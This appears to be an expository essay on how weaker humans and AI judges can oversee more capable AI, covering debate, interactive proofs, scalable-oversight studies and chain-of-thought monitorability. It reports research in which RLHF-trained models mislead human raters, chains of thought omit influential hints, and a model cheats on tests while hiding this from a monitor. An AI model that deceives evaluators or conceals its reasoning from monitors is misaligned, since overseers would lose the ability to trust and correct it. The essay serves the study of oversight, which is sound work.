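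Success also has to be clearly defined. The rules of chess define a win, but two people could agree that a city planner is brilliant and still disagree after ten years about whether she had made the city better. Even a clear goal determines only part of the result. You may be sure that your friend will get you to the airport but have no idea whether they will get a speeding ticket on the way. Yampolskiy emphasises that any goal can be reached in many ways, most of which have bad side effects.

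Some predictions about a superintelligence require less knowledge of its goal. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that the laws of physics already exclude some futures, however smart the minds in them are. Bostrom goes further and expects a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Nielsen's kind of prediction is safer because it depends only on physics, while Bostrom's also assumes that a superintelligence would want the resources in space, which is plausible for many goals but not all.

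### Relying on a price

People rely on share prices without being able to predict them. Suppose a share costs $50, and an outsider could tell from yesterday's newspaper that it would be worth $60 next week. Professional traders could tell too, and they would buy the share until its price was close to $60. The outsider therefore can't predict whether the price will go up or down, and her best estimate of the share's worth is the price itself.

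A share price may be badly wrong, and it could halve tomorrow. An investor can rely on it only in the sense that she doesn't know whether it is too high or too low. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* extends this idea to minds. A mind is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't predict which way its estimates will be off. It is instrumentally efficient if the observer can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it uses. Both depend on who is observing. An employee who has discovered a fraud at the company, for example, may know which way its share price will move.

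People could once learn what kinds of mistakes chess programs tended to make. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* says that an unaided person can now find no pattern in their play except that they make winning moves. But a program with a winning record can still have predictable weaknesses. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, in 14 games out of 15. He used a strategy that another program had found by looking for KataGo's weaknesses.

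Share prices are hard to beat because traders make money by correcting them. Where traders can't do this, prices can stay wrong even though many people know it. For example, someone who thinks a house is overpriced can decline to buy it but can't easily bet that its price will fall. A single very smart mind may have nobody correcting it. It may also have reasons to misstate its beliefs, so an observer who can't find a bias in its estimates still needs to know that it is reporting them honestly.

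### Plans an observer can't imagine

An observer who can't predict a mind's exact choice might still know everything it could do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls a mind cognitively uncontainable if the observer can't hold all its possible strategies in her mind. Whether a mind is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but he knows that it won't knock the board over.

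In the strong form, the observer could see the plan in advance and still not understand why it would work. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand why running cold river water over the walls would help. But an air conditioner works because a liquid takes in heat when it evaporates indoors and gives off that heat when a compressor outside helps turn it back into a liquid. Someone who didn't know this couldn't tell from the sketch why the device would cool the house.

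The example is more about knowledge than intelligence. People in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today, and a patient teacher could have explained the sketch to them. Even without understanding the machine, they could have checked that it worked by feeling the cold air. So the example shows that an observer may be unable to understand a plan at the time, but not that there are plans she could never understand.

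Arguments about how common such plans would be depend on how well people understand the subject. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital article that gives reasons on both sides. Human psychology is complicated and people keep finding surprising ways to influence one another, so a smarter mind could probably find more. Chemistry is much better understood, and nobody expects even a very smart mind to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. But people in the tenth century couldn't have foreseen the technology of the twentieth, which is a reason to be cautious about such confidence.

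A mind can also be unpredictable because it is different, even if it is less able. Yudkowsky points out that an AI system might surprise people by searching among possibilities they find hard to think about, even if it is less competent overall. For example, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that improves circuits by trial and error to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program had no information about radio and couldn't hold a conversation or play chess, but it produced a circuit that used tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

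Failing to predict a mind is poor evidence that it is smarter than you. Someone who picks chess moves by rolling dice is hard to predict but easy to beat. Surprising moves are a sign of superior ability only if they keep leading to good results.

### Can a character be smarter than the author?

Campbell's rejection letter suggests a rule for fiction that Yudkowsky calls Vinge's law. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, a realistic character can't be significantly smarter than the author, because the author would have to be that smart to know how the character would think.

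An obvious reply is that authors have more time than their characters. An author can spend a month of working days, or about 576,000 seconds, on an insight that the character has in one second. She can look things up, ask experts and throw away her first ten ideas. She can also work backwards. When Sherlock Holmes meets Dr Watson, he sees at once that Watson has been in Afghanistan. Arthur Conan Doyle had already decided where Watson had been and only needed to supply the clues. He could also ensure that Holmes was right, although a tanned face and an injured arm could have many other explanations.

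This works well for characters who think faster than their authors or remember more. It doesn't help with an idea the author couldn't have or recognise in any amount of time. Bostrom makes this distinction between speed and quality superintelligence. An author can still write about such a character by showing the results and leaving out the reasoning, much as an observer can predict that Deep Blue will win without knowing how. Lem does something similar with Honest Annie, who never speaks to people.

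### Approving a smarter successor

An AI system that designs a smarter system, or rewrites its own program to become smarter, has the same problem as Deep Blue's programmers. It has to decide whether to approve the new system without knowing what that system will do. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it can't check the successor's choice in every situation, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. It has to reason about the design in general terms, which they call Vingean reflection.

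Deep Blue's programmers could do this because they understood how the program compared positions and knew that it was trying to win. Soares and Fallenstein use two military examples to show that the task can become much harder. Engineers might be able to prove that a drone will obey certain rules about when to fire. It is harder to prove that an artificial general will run a whole war acceptably, because a general has to invent strategies that the engineers never considered.

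An agent that wants to be extremely sure might demand a mathematical proof that its successor reasons correctly. It might argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning must be sound too. But Löb's theorem shows that a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. If the agent could prove that sentence for every P, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and would therefore prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent agent that reasons within such a system can't prove that everything it proves is true, and it can't prove this about a successor that uses the same system.

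A formal system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is sound, but an agent that relied on such proofs would have to give each agent it built a weaker system than its own. Soares and Fallenstein report partial solutions in simplified models. Reasoning with probabilities instead of proofs doesn't automatically remove the difficulty, since early attempts met many of the same obstacles.

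## When can a weaker judge trust a stronger mind's work?

To find two whole numbers other than 1 and 8051 that multiply to 8051, most people would divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime in turn. They would succeed only at the twenty-third prime, 83. Someone who hears that the answer is 83 × 97 can quickly confirm it by multiplying, without knowing how the other person found the numbers. He may have noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or he may have guessed.

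The larger the number, the greater the difference in difficulty between finding its factors and checking them. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but nobody has published a way to recover them from the product in a reasonable time on today's computers. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on this. A judge can therefore confirm some results that she could never have found, even if she can't predict or follow the mind that found them.

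Other answers are harder to check. If an expert says, correctly, that 8053 has no factors except 1 and itself, the judge has no factors to multiply together, and the obvious check is to divide 8053 by each of the 24 primes up to 89. Similarly, a chess player can show that a move gives checkmate by playing it, but to show that a quiet move is the best one available, she would have to consider all the others.

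### Testing an expert who knows more

A judge can sometimes test this harder kind of claim by asking the right questions. Suppose two airlines each fly between 30 cities. Their networks have the same structure if renaming the first airline's cities could turn its route map into the second's. An expert who says the structures are the same can give the judge the list of new names to check route by route. If the expert says they differ, he has no such list to show, and the judge can't try all of the roughly 2.7 × 10³² possible renamings.

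In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described a way to test an expert's claim that two networks of cities differ in structure. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, replaces its city names with numbers in random order, and shows the expert only the result, asking which network it came from. If the structures differ, an expert able to compare them will always be right. If they are the same, the renumbered network could equally well have come from either, so even the smartest mind could only guess. A bluffer would have about one chance in a million of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

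Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. The judge can be much less able than the expert, and the expert doesn't have to be honest. At the end the judge is almost certain that the networks differ, though she may have no idea how. She has to keep the coin toss secret, because an expert who could read the result in her face, as the horse Hans read his questioners, would pass without knowing anything about the networks.

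Another method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises their main theoretical result. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only fairly short calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

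For example, suppose one debater claims that White can force checkmate from a given chess position within the next ten moves, counting both sides. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 590 trillion ways to play those ten moves, but the judge only needs to know the rules and look at one of them. The debater who made the claim plays White and the other plays Black. If the claim is true, White will give checkmate whatever Black tries, and if it is false, Black will escape.

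Real debaters don't play perfectly. A dishonest one might give an argument with a mistake in one of its thousands of steps. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the mistake, which leaves the judge with nothing to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions newer forms of debate designed to reduce this risk.

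All these methods need an exactly defined claim. Two networks either have the same structure or they don't, and the rules of chess determine when the king is in checkmate. No such rules determine whether a drug's benefits are worth its side effects or whether a plan for a city is a good one. A debate about such questions may never reach a point that the judge can simply check.

### Hard questions and helpful arguments

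Science questions often have right answers that a non-expert can't confirm. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from other fields got only 34 percent right, where guessing would give 25 percent, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over half an hour per question. Experts in the right field got 65 percent, or 74 percent after allowing for errors they identified in retrospect. A non-expert who believed one of these experts would do much better than she could alone, but would still often be wrong.

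These non-experts had nobody to argue with. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether a debate would help. They gave two copies of a language model a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers, and told each copy to defend a different answer. The judges couldn't read the story, but software showed them which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent when they questioned a single adviser who might be defending the right or the wrong answer, and 60 percent with no help. The figures for AI judges in the same three conditions were 76, 54 and 48 percent.

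In the experiments with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while a more persuasive single adviser made it less accurate. Arguing better helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent, probably because the story contained more evidence for the right answer. When a single adviser had the wrong answer, there was no opponent to point out what the adviser had left out.

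Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experts' only advantage over the judges was having read the story. A judge who could read it too would have needed no help, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts who reason better than the judge. The genuine quotations also mattered, because without them a debater could have invented a different story in which his answer was right.

Debate helped less when judges could see everything the debaters saw. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on tasks including mathematics, coding and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When debaters had no hidden information, AI judges didn't consistently do better with a debate than alone. Stronger debaters made the judges only slightly more accurate.

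Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker AI model judge solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was right. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only from the proposer. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just repeating them. A single criticism helped about as much as a longer debate.

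Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation makes sense. Finding a mistake in a program can take hours, but someone who is told that it fails when the input is zero can check by running it. A good critic helps by finding mistakes that the judge can then check. If the judge can't check the objection either, she knows only that two experts disagree.

### Training an AI to win approval

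A judge's approval also becomes less reliable if an AI system learns to seek it. Developers commonly train language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a program learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of this training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

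Wen and colleagues asked people to judge answers to questions about a long text, and computer programs written to solve set problems. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers and how often they misjudged answers overall. The first rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the ratings | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Mistaken judgements, before and after training |
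|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments about such texts | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests as a substitute for ratings | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In one case, people were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

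In the programming task, people spent slightly more time on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, so people relied more on their tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and defended one answer throughout, whereas before training it had sometimes switched answers partway through.

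These models were small by today's standards, and the judges had only three minutes to check an answer against a text that takes about 15 minutes to read. Longer checks would have caught more mistakes. But no one had instructed the models to mislead people, and their answers did so far less when Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness. Training on people's approval made that approval weaker evidence that an answer was right.

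### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an AI trying to defeat it, and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. As in chess, the overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between its rating and its opponent's. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

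In the debate game, the overseer is the judge and wins by choosing the right answer. Judges with more general ability did better, while the debaters' rating stayed roughly the same at every level of ability, as one would expect if a better debater also faces a better opponent. The result for judges is encouraging if a judge can improve, but people can't raise their own general ability much.

Engels and colleagues also studied chains of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. They estimated this overall chance, using the best number of steps, when the strongest model was 400 Elo points above the first overseer.

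| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right one of two answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a story | 9.4% |

At a gap of 400 points, the estimate for debate is less than two percentage points above the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing, and it gets even closer to 50 percent as the gap grows. The estimates for the other games are much lower, but random players almost never win those games.

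The exact figures are doubtful because they come from straight lines fitted to games between AI models, no person judged the debates, and Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which style of answer people like. But the multiplication along the chain would apply to people too, because they would have to trust every overseer between themselves and the strongest AI.

### People judging AI in 2026

Newer studies with human judges give mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological topic that most people know little about, such as mirror life. They then read arguments by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about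 the topic.

Reading a debate between two copies of the model raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. People who instead questioned a single adviser, which defended the true statement in some cases and the false one in others, went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The debate result is less impressive than the 16-point rise suggests, because accuracy would have risen from 41 to about 50 percent even if the debate had only confused everyone into guessing.

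Combining judges seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues had groups vote after reading a debate, with confident votes counting for more, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate with other people added nothing. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent overall. AI judges benefited less consistently. When the researchers assigned them no starting beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, although that fall could be due to chance.

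In a larger study, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The questions included whether an AI system's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. Groups of three people who voted without help got 62.5 percent right, and a Claude Sonnet model got 65.3 percent. The groups and the model often made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78 percent.

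People were worse at catching an AI's mistakes when it helped them. One method gave people up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons for each. On questions Sonnet got wrong by itself, groups of people were right 36.7 percent of the time without help and 20.6 percent with it. Another method had Google's Gemini split each question into parts and fill in most of the answers. The corresponding figures were 36.2 and 21.8 percent. People did better with help on questions the models got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

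When the right answer was on Sonnet's list but wasn't its first choice, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time on a set of questions about lying, and 16 percent on a set about values. They did worse than if they had chosen from the list at random, even though they didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred. The reasons given for the wrong answers may have been more convincing, as Wen and colleagues also found after training on approval.

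Researchers have tested these methods more than developers have used them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using debate or similar forms of oversight in production.

### Choosing an expert without checking

When a judge can't check the work, she can look for reasons to trust the expert. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, their credentials and other assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, their track records, and whether other experts agree with them. These work fairly well for choosing a doctor, but less well for judging an AI system far more capable than any human expert.

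Goldman thought a novice could learn something from an argument even if she couldn't tell whether its premises were true. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps avoiding them, the first probably knows more. But an AI system far more capable than its audience might have a good reply to every objection whether or not it was right. Its success in answering objections would be more useful evidence if an equally capable system were trying to prove it wrong, as in a debate.

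Agreement is good evidence only if the experts reach their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose two advisers are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will be right 94 percent of the time when they agree. If one merely repeats the other, they will still be right only 80 percent of the time. Human experts couldn't confirm an answer that was beyond all of them, so the agreement would have to come from other AI systems, which may have learned from much of the same material. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for mistakes by people and a model. Agreement between different models is therefore some evidence, but weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

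Credentials usually come from people who know the subject. A medical board can examine a young doctor because its members are doctors themselves. Examiners much less able than an AI system would need questions whose answers they could check. They could write such questions in some subjects, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors, but they couldn't test the system's judgement about foreign policy this way. Even a perfect score on questions that human experts can answer wouldn't show how reliable the system was on harder ones.

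A novice can often guess what might bias a human expert. She may be wary of a drug trial if the manufacturer paid for it, and she knows that most doctors want to keep their licences. She may not have a comparable idea of what goals an AI system has, but she can still find out who sells it and how they trained it. If they trained it on human approval, she has reason to suspect that it will tell her what she wants to hear.

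Track records are the most reliable evidence, because people can often recognise success without understanding how the expert achieved it. In Goldman's example, a novice can't calculate when the next eclipse will happen, but she can look up on the predicted day and see whether the astronomer was right. People could likewise see whether the bridges an AI system designed stayed up and the patients it treated recovered.

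A track record can establish reliability only up to a point. An adviser who fails in 1 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure, so 300 straight successes are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 straight successes. The new cases also have to resemble the old ones. A system's success in predicting a thousand eclipses is little evidence that its economic policy will work.

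The record also has to come from someone other than the expert. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him because their accounts had shown steady gains for years, but he had made up the gains. Someone could also be honest about small matters for years in order to deceive people about a large one. The police or a rival may discover a human expert's fraud, but people might not be able to discover fraud by a much abler mind.

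### Authority over people who can't assess it

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers giving a superintelligent AI authority to make decisions in some limited area of government, rather than only advise on them, and assumes that it tries to do the job properly. Rost argues that theories of legitimate government take for granted that the people who govern and the people they govern have roughly similar minds, a condition Rost calls cognitive comparability.

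The philosopher John Rawls, for example, held that political power is legitimate only if those who exercise it can justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens can't accept or reject reasons they are unable to assess. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to be their boss.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its calculations were simple enough for people to understand, but the company that made it kept them secret. The court let judges use the estimates with warnings, but not to determine a sentence. Disclosing the calculations would have solved the secrecy problem, but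 disclosure wouldn't help citizens with a mind whose reasoning they couldn't understand.

Central banks show how people can control experts without fully understanding them. Legislators can see whether inflation is near its target, question the bank's governors and replace them. If one of these controls is weak, the others can still work. Rost argues that if the expert were a superintelligent AI, all these controls would weaken together, because each depends on legislators being able to judge for themselves how well the AI is doing.

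Such an authority could still be legitimate on an instrumental view, which holds that a government is legitimate to the extent that it produces just results. If an AI system reliably produced better results than people could, its citizens would have a reason to obey it even if they couldn't follow its reasoning. Rost considers this the strongest argument for AI government, but replies that people would still need some way to tell whether the results were good. They would have to choose measures, such as income or life expectancy, and decide whether these captured what they cared about. The AI might understand how well the measures did so better than anyone else, and might also be able to influence them, in which case people would be relying on the AI to tell them whether to rely on it.

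This reply is strongest where good results are hard to recognise. Citizens can tell without an AI system's help whether their children are dying of cholera or their tap water is brown. They are less able to judge a policy whose main effects will appear in a century, or to know what would have happened under a different government.

Rost also expects that a superintelligent authority would lose its advantage if it had to use only reasoning that people could follow. That isn't necessarily so. A mind may find an answer in a way nobody else could follow and then justify it in a way anyone can check, as with 83 × 97. The same might be true of a treaty or a tax reform. Citizens could then assess an authority's decisions only when those decisions had short, checkable justifications, and no one knows how often they do in politics.

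Another objection is that Rost's conclusion is built into the standards, since democratic theories require citizens to be able to assess their governments. Rost replies that some existing institutions meet these standards better than others, and that central banks, for instance, largely meet the requirement of accountability. This shows that the standards can be met, but someone who cares only about results can still reject them. Rost suggests limiting any authority a superintelligent AI might have to areas where people could judge the outcomes. Managing a city's traffic might qualify, since anyone can see how long journeys take and how many people die on the roads.

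## Can people follow the reasoning of today's AI systems?

Citizens could judge more of an AI authority's decisions if they could read how it reached them. Many of today's language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Developers have people and other AI models check this text for mistakes and signs of bad intentions.

Suppose a pupil multiplies 17 by 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. His working is legible if a reader can make it out, and faithful if it reflects what produced his answer. If he copied 408 from a neighbour and added the working afterwards, it isn't faithful, though a reader could still learn from it why 17 × 24 is 408. Even when the working is both legible and faithful, a reader who doesn't know that she can split 24 into 20 and 4 might not see why it gives the right answer.

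### Can people read what models write?

A language model writes text piece by piece and does a limited amount of calculation for each piece. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) that the calculation for a single piece isn't enough for problems that need a search of unknown length, such as a hard logic puzzle. If the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back, it can take as many steps as the problem needs. On such problems, some of the reasoning therefore has to appear in the text, but not necessarily in a form people can read.

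In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring two properties of a model's written reasoning from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning someone would need to reach the same answer. A complete proof in a language the reader doesn't know would score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A clear text that skips the hardest step would score well for legibility but lower for coverage.

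An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the scoring. To check it, the researchers spoiled some good chains of thought by putting them into code or deleting steps, and the scores fell as they should. They then had five models' reasoning scored on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. Average legibility ranged from 97.3 to 99.9 percent of the maximum score, and average coverage from 95.3 to 99.4 percent. These figures include only questions the models answered correctly, and no person tried to follow the reasoning.

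In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models and found that most of them, though not Anthropic's Claude models, sometimes wrote passages that made no sense to people or to AI judges, followed by a readable answer. The strange passages seemed to help the models reach their answers, because accuracy fell by 53 percent when the models could use only the legible parts. But when a model tried the same question many times, its more legible attempts were no more or less likely to be right. The reasoning was also less legible on harder questions.

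The two studies seem to contradict each other, particularly since both included DeepSeek-R1, which Emmons and colleagues scored at 99.2 percent for legibility. The results may differ partly because Emmons and colleagues left out wrong answers, where a model is more likely to have become confused. A set of texts that averages near 100 percent can also still include a few very strange ones, and those may be the ones a monitor most needs to read.

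A text that an AI judge rates as perfectly legible can still be hard for a person to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had 100 people read reasoning about which events happened at the same time. One group read DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, and others read summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or short correct derivations produced by a simple program. On a five-point scale for whether they could follow each step without confusion, readers gave R1's text 3.46 and the program's derivations 4.84. They also found R1's text the most demanding and frustrating to read.

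Bhambri and colleagues then trained four smaller models on each kind of text. Training on R1's chains of thought gave the highest accuracy for three of the four, although people liked those chains least. The ratings show only how clear the text felt to readers, because nobody tested their understanding. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that text useful for training a model will also suit human readers.

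### Does the text show what produced the answer?

In a common test of faithfulness, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. The rate at which they mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Words acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6 percent of the final answers, so someone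 who reads only the answer usually won't learn of it.

These rates depend on how the responses are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend on the kind of hint. In another study that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

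*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole method on the grounds that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A buyer who turns down a house because of the price and the damp may tell a friend only about the price. Her explanation is incomplete, but it isn't false. This is a good reason not to treat every omission as a lie, but it is less reassuring to someone who monitors a model, because the missing reason may be the one that matters.

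Models can give misleading reasons even without artificial hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a sensible-looking argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong. Since the models did this systematically for some questions, something other than the stated facts seems to have decided the answer.

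Even in a good chain of thought, a reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting a model 50 times from each point in its own reasoning and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In symbols:

importance of a step = chance of that answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry problem, the model made two remarks that look much alike. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem's set-up, and the chance didn't change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. In that step the model found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

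Only about 2 percent of steps changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues trained other models to find these steps from the text alone. Of the half percent of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55 to 60 percent mattered when the final answer was wrong, but only 8 to 16 percent when it was right. It was therefore harder to tell from the text how a model had succeeded than how it had failed.

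This measure concerns what changed the outcome, which differs from what the argument logically needs. If a model always gets a certain sum right, writing it down doesn't change the model's chance of success, even though the conclusion depends on the sum. The sum is relevant to whether the conclusion follows, and the sign error to why this model reached that conclusion when it might not have.

### Ability or training?

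If more able models always reasoned less legibly, people would gradually lose the ability to follow AI reasoning as AI improved. But developers could help keep that reasoning legible if its legibility depends more on how they train models than on how able the models are.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether a strong model's reasoning helps a weaker one. They showed two small language models more and more of a chain of thought, from the first few percent to the whole, and checked at each step whether the small models could get the right answer. They used only problems that all 12 strong models had solved. The table shows some of the results. Rank 1 means the reasoning helped most.

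| Model | Average accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

Across all 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to be slightly less helpful (a correlation of −0.39). But three models with almost the same accuracy ranked first, third and tenth in helpfulness, so accuracy explains only a small part of the differences. The weak readers were also AI models, and people may need other kinds of help.

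In Young's results, a model's training and family predicted how often it mentioned hints better than its size did, which also suggests that ability isn't the main cause. The best evidence comes from changing the training of a single model. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, as developers do to save money. Its combined score for legibility and coverage on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then trained it to make its reasoning more informative about its answers. This recovered 56 percent of the loss and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length.

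The second round of training rewarded the model according to this formula, leaving aside an adjustment for the length of the answer:

reward = log(chance of the answer after its own reasoning / average chance of that answer after every reasoning tried)

Suppose the model attempts a question four times, and its first attempt ends in the answer B. The probability of B is 80 percent after the first attempt's reasoning and nearly zero after the reasoning in each of the other three, so the average is 20 percent. The ratio of 80 to 20 is 4, and the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. If B were equally likely after all four, the ratio would be 1 and the reward 0, since the reasoning would reveal nothing about the answer. A model could exploit this reward by using a private code in which, say, "let me check" means B. Anwar and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing which answers follow from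 a given text.

They also tried this on a smaller model that they had trained to pass visible programming tests while hiding from a monitor that its programs didn't really work. At first, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught 1.4 percent of the cheating. After the new training it caught 37.4 percent, and the share of solutions that cheated fell from 86.3 to 26.6 percent. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, but the new training brought about these changes without changing the model's size.

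Developers may also make a model's reasoning harder to read without meaning to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that people used to write or rate nearly all the material that shaped a model. Developers now train reasoning models largely by rewarding right answers, which does not particularly encourage readable reasoning.

The difficulty of the problem also affects how easy the reasoning is to follow, so the effect of a model's ability is hard to isolate. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning became less monitorable as logic puzzles got larger, which agrees with Jose's finding about hard questions. People give harder problems to more able models, so the reasoning they see in practice could become harder to follow as models improve, even if a better model wrote more clearly than an older one on the same problem.

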